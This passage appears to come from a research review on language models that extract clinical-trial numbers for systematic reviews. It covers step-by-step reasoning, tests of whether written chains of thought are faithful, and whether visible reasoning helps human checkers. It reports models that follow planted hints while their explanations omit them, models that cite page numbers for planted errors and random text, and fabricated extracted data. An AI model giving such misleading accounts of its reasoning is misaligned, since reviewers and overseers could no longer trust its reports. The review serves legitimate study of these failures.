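Jullien and colleagues also fine-tuned the small models on 500 examples. Training on direct answers slightly lowered their average score, from 0.535 to 0.514, while training on step-by-step reasoning raised it from 0.591 to 0.677. Explanations helped more here than in Pronesti and colleagues' study, possibly because GPT-4o-mini wrote them without seeing the answers and the researchers kept only those that reached the right one. Llama's explanations for the Cochrane trials started from the answer.

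Step-by-step reasoning has had mixed results in finding the population, intervention and outcome in an abstract, which reviewers need before they can look for numbers. Hao, Duan and Wang (2026), in *Advancing Evidence-Based Medicine for Population, Intervention, Comparison, and Outcome Element Recognition*, tested Llama 3.2 3B on two versions of the task. In the version where the model had to copy out the exact words, its average F1 was 73.9% with step-by-step instructions and 73.2% with two worked examples instead. The step-by-step instructions raised precision but lowered average recall, the share of the right phrases that the model found, from about 74% to 70%.

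In the other version, the model classified whole sentences, and steps helped a lot. On the larger of two datasets, F1 for sentences about the intervention was 70.4% with steps and 24.5% with the examples. The examples may have been unusually bad, but we can't check this because Hao and colleagues don't report a score for the plain prompt.

### Deriving and copying

These results suggest that written steps help when the model has to derive a value and hurt when it only has to copy one. A plausible reason is that a language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so it can use an intermediate result in the next step. To get the belimumab count, it could write down the percentage and the participant total before multiplying them. Copying the 8 from Hawkey's table requires no intermediate result, and extra text only adds chances to use the wrong row.

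The best support comes from outside medicine, in *AdaThinking-E* (2026), which compares models with and without thinking on documents and charts. Thinking helped with charts that required calculation. It helped less with extracting information and sometimes made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to hallucinations from overthinking. This is consistent with the small benefit that Hao and colleagues found for copying phrases.

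But the closest test on clinical trials does not support this explanation. In the data from Jullien and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 0.190 for comparing two stated numbers and by 0.187 for deriving one. For the small models, the average gain was 0.069 for comparisons and 0.029 for derivations, and two of the four got worse at derivations. A weak model may make too many arithmetic mistakes for the extra steps to help. There were only 95 derivation statements, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

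A test on patient records also found no clear pattern. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 301 questions, classified by how many steps they needed. Without thinking, the model got 30.6% of the single-fact questions right and 17.6% of those that combined at least four sources or periods. If reasoning steps mainly help with derivation, thinking should have narrowed this gap, but it didn't do so significantly, even with five times the thinking budget.

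This is only modest evidence against the explanation. Basu cut every record to 8,000 characters, which may partly explain the low scores, and the hardest questions included long summaries rather than calculations. The 301 questions may also have been too few to detect a moderate benefit.

The distinction between deriving and copying probably leaves out the hardest part of extraction, choosing what to copy. Hawkey's 8 is printed in the paper, but the model has to choose the right outcome, time point and arm before copying it. Reasoning steps could help with that choice by making the model compare the row heading with the question. That would explain why they help models classify sentences and check statements, tasks that often involve no calculation.

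Researchers could test both ideas on CochraneForest by sorting the results into three groups: numbers printed once in an obvious place, numbers printed among several similar candidates, and numbers that the reviewer must calculate. They would run the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. If the steps help only with calculation, accuracy would improve only in the third group, but if they also help the model choose between similar numbers, it would improve in the second group too.

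### Better prompts and newer models

Wu and colleagues deliberately used generic prompts, but more specific ones seem to work better. *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (2026) found that a fixed reasoning template with no examples barely helped models identify how medical terms in a sentence were related. The step-by-step method that worked best had models set out their reasoning in a structured format. A reviewer's form for trial data, with boxes for the row, arm and time point, would be a similar format.

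In *SciLitBench* (2026), Zabaleta and Lin tested 22 open models on deciding which full papers belonged in a review. Requiring the models to reason through the inclusion criteria raised their F2 score, which favours finding every relevant paper, from 0.681 to 0.708. Zabaleta and Lin used a second model to turn each reply into a yes or no, so formatting mistakes should have mattered less than in Wu's test. Adding researchers' quoted evidence and short justifications to worked examples raised the score more, from 0.551 to 0.633.

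Other tests from 2026 gave equally mixed results. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) found no advantage in asking 11 models to reason step by step on medical questions rather than answer directly. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), which used questions about hospital discharge summaries, step-by-step reasoning modestly helped stronger models and made some others slightly worse. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found a much larger difference between separately trained thinking and non-thinking versions of a medical model. The thinking version scored 9.6 points higher on hard open-ended health questions. None of these tests involved extracting trial results.

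Newer systems extract trial data much more accurately, but it isn't clear how much of that comes from reasoning. In *EviSearch* (2026), a single pass over prostate cancer trials got 89.0% of values right, and an agent that searched the papers got 92.3%. The full system, which reads each value a second time, got 91.7%. A single pass can still make many errors on a difficult table. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors in 8 of 12 subgroup rows from one cancer trial and left out two. The same model got the whole table right in a system that proposed values and then reread the paper to correct them.

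Comparing a model's accuracy with and without reasoning has also become harder. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well models organise research papers, found that the lowest reasoning setting doesn't always switch reasoning off. Of the eight models it ran at both the lowest and highest settings, three did better at the highest and five did worse. A clean test of how well models extract trial numbers would need a model whose reasoning can be turned off completely, or a pair of separately trained versions like KMed-31B's.

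## Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

In tests on medical exam questions, a model's written reasoning usually seems to have little influence on its answer. Most answers stayed the same when researchers removed the evidence the model cited, cut its chain of thought short or changed details in the question. But these results are weaker evidence that the reasoning has little influence than they seem, because in many of the tests a good reasoner would also have kept the answer. No published test of this kind appears to have used a model that extracts numbers from trial papers.

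### Three ways to test faithfulness

One way researchers test faithfulness is to edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. For example, if a model has written that 8 of 23 transplant patients in Hawkey's trial reached remission, a researcher can change the 8 to a 5 and let the model continue. If it answers 5, the chain influenced the answer. If it answers 8, the number came from somewhere else, most likely the paper.

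The researcher can also make the same change in the trial paper and run the model from the start. A model that reads the paper should then write 5 in both the chain and the answer. The trial has the same counts for the activity index and for endoscopy, so this test could also show which row the model used. If the researcher changes only the activity index row and the model still answers 8, it took the number from the endoscopy row, from another mention in the paper or from memory.

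The third way is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as a note that a colleague recorded 5 remissions. If the model switches its answer to 5 and cites Table 2 without mentioning the colleague, its written reasoning leaves out what caused the switch.

Studies tend to use "faithfulness" for three different properties. Editing the written steps tests whether the answer depends on them, editing the source paper tests whether the model relies on it, and adding a hint to the prompt tests whether the written steps mention what influenced the answer.

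### Removing evidence and planting hints

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They asked the models for at most five reasoning steps, each with an exact quote from the question. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and ran the model again. On average, about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

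Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning steps often don't drive the predictions. But they removed the passages from the question, not from the model's written reasoning, and the model then solved the altered question from scratch. The test therefore shows how much the answer depends on one piece of evidence, but not whether it depends on what the model wrote.

Exam questions also contain a lot of redundant evidence. One describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. If the mention of silver hair is blacked out, the other clues still point to the same diagnosis, so a doctor would probably give the same answer even if the hair had been one of their real reasons.

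Accuracy fell slightly for all three models when steps were removed, which doesn't fit the paper's further claim that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them. That claim compares two rates with different denominators. For GPT-5, the published figures imply that removals spoiled about 5% of answers that were originally right and corrected about a third of those that were wrong. But GPT-5 started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so the removals did more harm than good overall. Wrong answers are also often low-confidence, and some might have changed on a rerun with nothing removed.

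The hint results are harder to explain away. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as correct, Gemini chose that option 85% of the time, Claude 80% and GPT-5 74%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. Someone reading GPT-5's explanation would therefore usually find reasons for the wrong answer but no mention of the hint that led to it.

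Stating the correct answer outright is a strong hint, and a model trained to follow instructions may well accept it. A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer to every worked example was B, the models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

In evidence extraction, a number somebody else has already recorded is the equivalent of a hint. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers put deliberate errors into human-extracted data, then had a model check the data against the sources. The model caught only one of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved all 40 cells that the researchers had filled by swapping rows or columns, and gave page numbers for them. It cited specific pages as the source of two cells of random text. These citations look like explanations written to fit an answer the model already had.

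### Changing the question or the chain

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* reports a larger set of tests, covering 14 models and 30 kinds of edit. Thirteen of the edits change the question, for example by altering the patient's age, negating a symptom or turning "mild" into "severe". In one case, the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended acetazolamide.

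For the edits that changed demographics, negation or severity, the researchers recorded whether the new chain registered the change and whether the answer changed. These are the results for 10,615 edited questions, from the 11 models whose chains they had stored:

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain registers the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain doesn't register the change | 72.9% | 16.6% |

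The researchers treat the 72.9% as their main evidence that the chain and the answer are disconnected. They calculated it by searching each chain for the new wording. Using a language model to score the chains by meaning gave a similar figure, 74.3%.

However, two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither found that the correct answer had clearly changed, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. Leaving the edit out of the chain can also be reasonable. For example, a doctor who is asked which drug prevents altitude sickness doesn't need to comment on the patient's age. The clinicians didn't judge whether a careful chain would have mentioned the edits. The mountain sickness example is stronger evidence because the chain contradicts the question.

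The 16.6% is arguably more worrying. The answer changed for 19.5% of the edited questions, and the chain reflected the edit in only about one in seven of those cases. The original answer was usually still defensible, so many of these changes were probably unnecessary, and a reader of the chain wouldn't know what had caused them. Some of them have an innocent explanation, since a small change in wording can lead a model to write a different argument without mentioning the edited word.

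The results for Qwen2.5-7B are especially relevant because Pronesti and colleagues started from that model. It kept its answer without registering the change in 94.0% of cases and registered the change in only 0.4%. Training on trial papers may have made it more likely to register such changes, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The other 17 kinds of edit changed the chain itself. The researchers cut it short, deleted or reordered steps, or altered numbers, and then let the model continue. Accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of its original level for 11 of the 14 models. This is decent evidence that the chains weren't essential, but accuracy can stay the same even when answers change, for example if an edit spoils five right answers and corrects five wrong ones. The models could also still see the question, so they could have solved it again.

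The researchers call these chains "decorative", meaning that they don't drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker claim than calling the chains unfaithful, which would mean that they misdescribe what did drive the answer. A decorative chain might still help someone check the result.

### Edits that should change the answer

An edit that implies a different answer is easier to interpret. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and colleagues (2026) took two medical models that answer questions about scans and made such edits to their own reasoning. Each edit changed one detail, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and the researchers counted how often the model gave the answer that the edited reasoning implied.

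When the researchers put the edited text in place of the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med gave the answer it implied 73.5% of the time and MedGemma 61.6%. So for these models and questions, the written reasoning usually influenced the answer. But when the researchers presented the same edits as outside evidence in a new prompt, the figures fell to 33.3% and 55.9%. Someone using only the second method would have concluded that LLaVA-Med mostly ignores its reasoning.

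In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's thinking. They tested 12 open reasoning models on seven kinds of task, including checking claims against scientific tables and answering questions about medical abstracts. They counted an output as faithful only if the model's reasoning and answer agreed both with and without the planted text, and the planted text changed the reasoning or the answer. They judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful.

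Most failures were of the first kind, where the output contradicted itself without explanation. A reader can often spot this lack of coherence. The second requirement is more debatable. Under the paper's definition, a model seems to count as unfaithful if it finds the planted mistake, explains it and returns to its original answer, even though a reviewer would want it to do this.

Han and colleagues also found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning can make a model less faithful even when it stays accurate. This could be a concern for Pronesti's best model, whose reward ignored the content of its reasoning, but the result may not apply because that model was apparently trained without supervised fine-tuning.

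### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain an answer. They say a faithful explanation must meet four conditions: its steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them, they include every important cause, and the reasoning is sound.

Their main argument is that a language model processes many things in parallel, while its chain of thought is a single sequence of text. For example, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined something like a lookup table of approximate sums with more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. Similarly, a model could write out a correct multiplication of 16.2% by 111 but have got its event count another way.

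Parallel processing also means that a model may have several routes to the same answer. If a researcher deletes one written step, another route can still produce that answer. This helps explain why chains are often unfaithful, but it also weakens the deletion tests, because a step may have contributed to the answer even if the model can reach it without that step. Another problem, which Barez and colleagues acknowledge, is that an edited chain may look so unlike the model's normal output that the model behaves unpredictably.

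They also classified 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model worked. Pronesti and colleagues similarly claim that expert-like steps ensure interpretability.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests count incomplete chains as unfaithful. A chain that leaves out one cause of an answer may still describe others correctly. They gave small models general reasoning questions with hints and found that, when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention it. They then tested whether those chains had still influenced the answers.

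To do this, they took a chain that a model had written after seeing the hint and attached it to the original question, without the hint. If *x* is the original question, *c* the normal chain and *c*ₕ the chain written after the hint, then

effect through the chain = P(hinted answer | *x*, *c*ₕ) − P(hinted answer | *x*, *c*)

When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was clearly different from zero for every model and set of questions. The hint changed the written reasoning, which then helped change the answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

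Written reasoning can help determine an answer and still mislead readers about where the answer came from. Suppose a reviewer's prompt includes a colleague's wrong figure of 5 remissions. The model might write "Table 2 shows 5 of 23" and then base its answer on that sentence, even though the figure came from the prompt. The reader would have to open Table 2 to find out that the sentence is false.

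Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mention hints more often if they get more attempts. With 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases, though the others stayed below 50%. Extra attempts barely helped for hints in metadata or formatting. They take the first result as evidence that many chains are merely incomplete. That may be right, but it does little to help a reviewer who sees only one chain. The language model they used to detect mentions had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. They reran two of their other tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

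The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues want to keep using them for communication and monitoring. They disagree mainly about how much it proves when a chain doesn't mention a hint.

### Different measures, different scores

Published estimates of how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges a hint include 39%, 59%, 75% and 95%. Some of this variation comes from differences in the questions, prompts and model versions. The choice of detector also matters a lot. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three detectors on the same 10,276 cases in which a model had followed a hint. A search for set phrases rated 74.4% of the reasoning chains faithful, the same search backed by a panel of language models rated 82.6% faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated 69.7% faithful.

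The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B placing first of 12 under the panel and seventh under Claude. The detectors disagreed most about hints that appeal to a person's opinion, where the panel rated 97.3% of chains faithful and Claude rated 53.9% faithful. The phrase search looked only for a mention of the hint, whereas Claude judged whether the model treated the hint as a reason for its answer.

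Afolabi and colleagues also searched for set phrases, so another detector might give a quite different figure from their 51% for Claude. The near-zero figures for GPT-5 and Gemini are probably more reliable, because hand checks of a sample agreed with the search. The search could still have missed subtle acknowledgements.

Tests that remove the chain can mislead as well. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes one such test that ranked two models in the opposite order to what was expected. Scores from different studies therefore can't show whether one model's reasoning is more faithful than another's.

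### From exam questions to trial numbers

Almost all the medical evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of answers. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed ways of testing clinical reasoning and called faithfulness the weakest area. They found only one clinical study that removed evidence to see whether the answer changed, and it used multiple-choice questions. Their search was selective, so they may have missed others.

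A model can answer multiple-choice questions in several ways without using its written reasoning. For example, it may pick the right option immediately and then justify it. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, reordering the options cut GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 77.3% to 38.5%. A drop this large is worth checking for a scoring error, but if the drop is real, the model's answers depended heavily on the order of the options, which is medically irrelevant.

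A model that extracts numbers has no answer options to choose from and is unlikely to guess "8 of 23", so it has to read the numbers, calculate them or remember them. It could remember them because its training data may include both the trial papers and the published reviews. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) raises this problem for 536 papers that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 read. The researchers couldn't check which papers the models had seen in training. They doubt that memory was the main reason for the models' accuracy, partly because the models did worst on items that required judgement, where memory helps least. But we would expect the same pattern if memory had helped with all the other items.

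The best way to tell whether a model is reading a source or answering from memory is to change the source. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, did this with football data. They changed facts such as players' nationalities and clubs' home countries while keeping the database consistent, asked 214 questions about both versions, and measured how far accuracy fell on the altered one.

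GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy didn't fall on questions that needed only one row of one table. It fell by 10 points on questions that required linking tables, and by 19 on those that also required comparing or ordering records. The researchers read explanations for answers that had changed and found that many openly relied on real-world facts instead of the table.

Copying the 8 from Hawkey's table is like the first kind of question. Calculating the belimumab count is more like the second, because the model has to link a percentage to a participant total elsewhere in the paper. The model might therefore follow the source reliably when it copies numbers, but sometimes fail to when it calculates them. But the size of a trial arm is much less widely known than a footballer's nationality, so memory should interfere less.

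The written steps may also matter more when the answer requires calculation. Barez and colleagues discuss the argument that models need to write intermediate steps to solve hard problems, so those steps must be part of how they get the answer. It is doubtful that this applies to a single multiplication, since the model in the belimumab example gave a count without writing any multiplication.

### Doubling a participant total

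The belimumab trial, where 16.2% of 111 people gives 18 events, is a good case for a direct test. A researcher could change the 111 to 222 everywhere in the paper and leave the percentage alone. The correct count would then be

16.2% × 222 = 35.96, so 36 people

The researcher would run the model on both versions and compare the chain with the count. There are four main possible results for the altered paper:

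| Total in the chain | Count in the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 222 | 36 | The chain and the count both follow the paper |
| 222 | 18 | The model read the new total but didn't use it, perhaps because it remembered the count |
| 111 or none | 36 | The count follows the paper, but the chain misstates or omits the total behind it |
| 111 or none | 18 | The model used memory, or the researcher missed a copy of the old total |

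A count of 35 would be informative too. It would support the suspicion that the model drops decimals instead of rounding.

The second result would be the most dangerous in a real review. With 18 events among 222 people on belimumab and 22 among 113 on placebo, the risk ratio is 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.74), so the drug would seem to more than halve the risk of serious adverse events. With the correct count of 36 events on belimumab, the risk ratio is 0.83 (0.52 to 1.35), and the result is inconclusive.

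The edit has to be consistent throughout the paper, because a careful model might reasonably reject the new total number of participants if the arms still add up to the old one. The researcher should also run the model on the original paper several times to see how much its answers vary by chance, and change something irrelevant, such as the average age, to check that the model's count stays the same.

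The chain and the count could both follow the paper without the chain determining the count, because the model could have read 222 once for the chain and again for the answer. To test this, the researcher would leave the paper at 111, write "16.2% of 222" into the chain and let the model finish. An answer of 36 would then have come from the chain, and an answer of 18 from the paper or from memory. The model might also flag the conflict and use 111, which would be the best response, so the researcher would have to read the outputs as well as tally the answers.

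No published study appears to have altered a trial's participant total like this and checked both the chain and the count. Wang and Liu come closest on the source side, but they used football data and asked for a brief explanation, not a chain of thought. Bhowal and colleagues come closest on the chain side, but their main results are for questions with fixed answers, mostly yes or no. The model built by Pronesti and colleagues is suitable for the test because it writes its reasoning before the numbers and is small enough for other researchers to run and edit.

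### Reasoning that readers can't see

Editing the chain is much harder with commercial models, because the company may show only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. Han and colleagues found that some commercial systems also check whether anyone has altered the reasoning. When the researchers put the altered reasoning in an ordinary message instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

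Users can also ask a model for an explanation, but it may not be the reasoning the model used. Afolabi and colleagues studied such explanations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason at length before they reply, and the five short steps in the reply may leave out most of that reasoning. AutoForest also has a commercial model explain where it found each number.

A step missing from a model's explanation is hard to interpret. If an explanation of the belimumab count contains no multiplication, the model may have skipped it, done it internally or written it in reasoning that the user never sees. A summary may also make the reasoning look tidier than it was, for instance by leaving out that the model first used the wrong total and then corrected it.

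A review team could run this test by editing the paper, without access to the hidden reasoning. They could double the total in a copy of the belimumab paper, give both versions to any commercial model that accepts documents, and see whether the count and the visible explanation changed together. They couldn't tell whether the hidden reasoning had produced either of them.

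## Does visible reasoning help people catch errors?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether visible reasoning helps people catch errors in evidence extraction. People who check a model's numbers usually make them more accurate, and they say they like seeing the model's reasoning. But no published trial appears to have shown some reviewers a model's numbers with the reasoning and others the same numbers without it.

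### A thought process beside each number

AutoForest comes closest. A user uploads trial papers as PDFs, and the software converts each to structured text and shows the two versions side by side. The user enters an intervention, comparator and outcome, or asks for a suggestion. The software then shows the numbers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted, along with the model's explanation, and the user can edit any number before the software draws the forest plot.

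Pronesti and colleagues write that the explanation helps users identify misinterpretations. However, they list as a limitation that AutoForest can't highlight the evidence in the paper, so a user who reads "Table 3" in the explanation still has to find the table and the right cell in it.

The side-by-side view can help users catch errors that the explanation can't reveal. In the 206 tables from the papers used to test AutoForest, the conversion got 97.8% of numerical cells right. If Claude received a wrong number from one of the other cells, it could explain its choice well and still be wrong. The converted text would contain the same wrong number, so a user would have to check the PDF to catch the error.

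### How many errors the users removed

Four clinical experts and four graduate students tested AutoForest on forest plots from 18 Cochrane reviews. They worked by hand in RevMan, Cochrane's software for reviews, and also with AutoForest, where they corrected whatever they thought was wrong. These are the results for data extraction:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by hand | 45.8% | 36.9% |
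| Accuracy of the tool alone | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy after human edits | 90.2% | 86.4% |
| Edit rate | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Time by hand | 70.4 minutes | 53.8 minutes |
| Time with the tool and edits | 29.8 minutes | 26.5 minutes |

The experts' edits cut the tool's error rate from 17.5% to 9.8%, a net reduction of about 44%. The students' edits cut it from 16.7% to 13.6%, a net reduction of about 19%. The experts edited 10.4% of the numbers, but the error rate fell by only 7.7 percentage points, so some of their edits probably replaced one wrong number with another or made a correct number wrong.

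The students' figures are slightly inconsistent, because editing 2.8% of the numbers can raise accuracy by at most 2.8 points, not 3.1. They may be averages over different things, so the edit rates are best treated as rough.

Still, the students left most of the errors in place. This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Or they may have checked carefully but been unable to tell which numbers were wrong, which is plausible given how badly they did by hand.

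Their risk-of-bias judgements fit the second explanation better. The students changed 14.3% of the tool's judgements, so they were willing to disagree with it, but accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 65.1%. The experts raised accuracy from 63.7% to 79.2%. They had scored 69.4% by hand, so experts working from the tool's draft were more accurate than either the experts or the tool alone.

### Eight people and a difficult answer key

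Eight participants are too few to say much about the difference between experts and students. One unusually careful expert or careless student could account for much of it.

The reported statistics also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Pronesti and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the time saved, using a test that compares each participant's results under two conditions, and they give a sample size of eight. With eight people, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can produce is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008, and only if all eight change in the same direction. They may have counted individual forest plots instead of people, which would overstate the evidence because results from the same person aren't independent.

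The manual scores are surprisingly low. In one printed example, an expert got three of eight numbers right, having failed to find the data for one trial and taken numbers from the wrong results section. Students also made many mistakes in other studies. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*, a crossover trial with 100 postgraduate students, found that errors remained even after the students double-checked the data.

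The answer key may explain some of the low scores. Participants had to match the numbers in a published review, but their task specified only an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. A label such as "clinical remission" can fit several results in one paper, as it does in Hawkey's trial. Claude faced the same ambiguity, but it may have seen some of the published reviews in training.

If the manual scores are artificially low, the study exaggerates the tool's advantage over working by hand. The estimates of 44% and 19% don't use the manual scores, so they are less affected. But they rely on the same answer key, and some of the "errors" that users didn't correct may have been reasonable readings of the paper.

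Participants also rated how useful the thought process was for understanding and verifying the extracted numbers, giving it an average of 4.25 out of 5. Given the reported spread, one person must have given it a 3, four people a 4 and three people a 5. The explanations for risk of bias averaged 4.13.

These ratings show that people liked the explanations, but they don't show that the explanations helped people find errors. The question also combines understanding a number with verifying it, and someone could find the text helpful only for understanding. Most importantly, no group used AutoForest with the thought process hidden. The experts might have removed 44% of the errors without seeing it, or more if they had spent that time reading the papers.

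### Larger trials of AI-assisted extraction

In the largest comparison in real reviews, AI-assisted extraction was slightly more accurate than human extraction and considerably faster. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, within six systematic reviews already under way, a design known as a study within reviews. One team extracted data in the usual way, while in the other, Claude extracted the data first and a person verified it. The reviews covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items.

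The AI-assisted process got 91.0% of items right, compared with 89.0% for people alone. Major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions, affected 2.5% of items with AI assistance and 2.7% without it. AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study. These results come from three older versions of Claude, the latest of which was 3.5 Sonnet from 2024.

The difference in accuracy is less certain than it would be with 9,341 independent items, because items from the same study aren't independent. The adjudicators checked the papers only when the two processes disagreed, which happened for 22.8% of items. If both made the same mistake, it counted as correct, so both accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high.

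Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a talk about the same study, gave a breakdown of the errors that remained after human checking:

| Type of error | AI-assisted | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

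Fabricated data was the only type of error that was more common with AI assistance, at about 75 items compared with 47 without it. The gap is small, but a checker should find these errors fairly easily by looking for the number in the paper. Some checkers presumably didn't look, or found a similar number and assumed it was the source.

This study compared two whole processes and didn't vary what the checkers saw, so it can't show whether an explanation helped them. These figures describe only the finished data, so they also don't show how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught.

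The talk does include an example of an explanation that would help a checker. Claude reported that 17 women (40.5%) were in the placebo arm of a trial whose paper gave figures only for men. When asked how it got this number, Claude said it had subtracted the number of men from the total. A checker can repeat the subtraction instead of searching the paper for a number it doesn't give. Claude gave this explanation afterwards, and it may not reflect how Claude actually got the number, but it helps the checker either way.

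*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for a study, now in progress, that tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data extraction from 100 trials in children. One team will extract and verify the data by hand, and the other will verify Claude's extraction against the papers. The researchers will also test whether Claude can find its own errors. The study won't compare checkers who see Claude's reasoning with checkers who don't.

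According to the protocol, Claude might remark, for example, that the mean age wasn't available and it used the median instead. This is also visible reasoning, and it's probably more useful to a checker than a confident account of how the model found an ordinary number, because it identifies a specific decision the checker might want to reverse.

### Missing data and difficult items

Missed data was the most common error in both arms of Gartlehner's study. When data is missed, a checker is less likely to have any reasoning to read than with any other kind of error.

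*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with Elicit, a commercial tool for literature reviews. The study compared Elicit's output for 20 randomised trials with summaries that human reviewers had written and double-checked. Across seven kinds of information, 4.3% of Elicit's extractions were different or wrong, but 45.7% left out something important. For the effects of the treatment, 19 of the 20 extractions were incomplete.

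Bianchi and colleagues conclude that people need to verify Elicit's output. That seems sensible, but they tested the tool without a human checker, so their study doesn't show how many of the gaps a person would have filled. They ran the study in August and September 2024, and Elicit has since added features, including extraction from tables.

Omissions are still a problem with newer models. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic studies, and most of the faults were partly correct answers with a detail missing, such as a range. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the most common error was marking information as "not specified" when it was in the paper. An explanation that listed the tables and sections the model had searched could help with this second kind of error, because a checker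 could then look elsewhere.

Checking also tends to be hardest where errors are most likely. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* tested an AI platform called ISLaR on a review of pneumococcal vaccines. For 61% of ISLaR's extraction errors, the human reviewers had also disagreed with each other. If a paper is ambiguous enough that two experienced people disagree, a third may well accept an answer that comes with a fluent explanation.

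### Using the reasoning to settle disagreements

A reviewer can extract the data before seeing the model's version. The model then can't influence the reviewer's first reading, and any disagreement shows the reviewer where to check for errors in either version. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted the data independently before they consulted Claude Sonnet 4.5. This saves less time than checking the model's answers, because people still do a full extraction.

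Elicit can be used in the same way, as a second reviewer. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with human double extraction on 30 articles. About 92% of what Elicit extracted was right, and it found 92% of what it should have found. For ChatGPT, the figures were 91% and 89%.

Elicit gives a supporting quote and a written reason for each value it extracts. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues used both to work out why Elicit and human reviewers disagreed about studies in the life and environmental sciences. They found eight errors in the human data, less than 1% of the total. They might have found the same errors by rereading the papers, but the quotes presumably made them quicker to find.

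Lagisz and colleagues also repeated the extractions from different user accounts. The values matched 90% of the time, but the quotes matched only 46% of the time and the reasoning 30%. When they compared the original results with those from a newer "high-accuracy" mode, the values matched 77% of the time, the quotes 10% and the reasoning never.

Some of these mismatches may be differences in wording, or may arise because a number appears in several places in a paper. But two reviewers checking the same value could see quite different explanations for it, and they might make different decisions if one explanation were convincing and the other obviously weak. A review team that wants a record of its checks would have to save the explanation as well as the value.

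### What makes an explanation convincing

People may trust an explanation because it is well argued, even if it isn't accurate. Afolabi and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer the same 30 medical questions that people had posted online. Five doctors rated the answers for accuracy, logical consistency and other qualities, and ten laypeople rated how trustworthy they seemed. None of the raters knew which model had written which answer.

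The doctors rated GPT-5's accuracy at 4.03 out of 5 on average, Claude's at 3.65 and Gemini's at 3.49. The laypeople's average ratings for trustworthiness were much closer, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83.

Afolabi and colleagues also calculated how closely trust followed the doctors' ratings from one question to the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship:

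| Model | Trust and logical consistency | Trust and medical accuracy |
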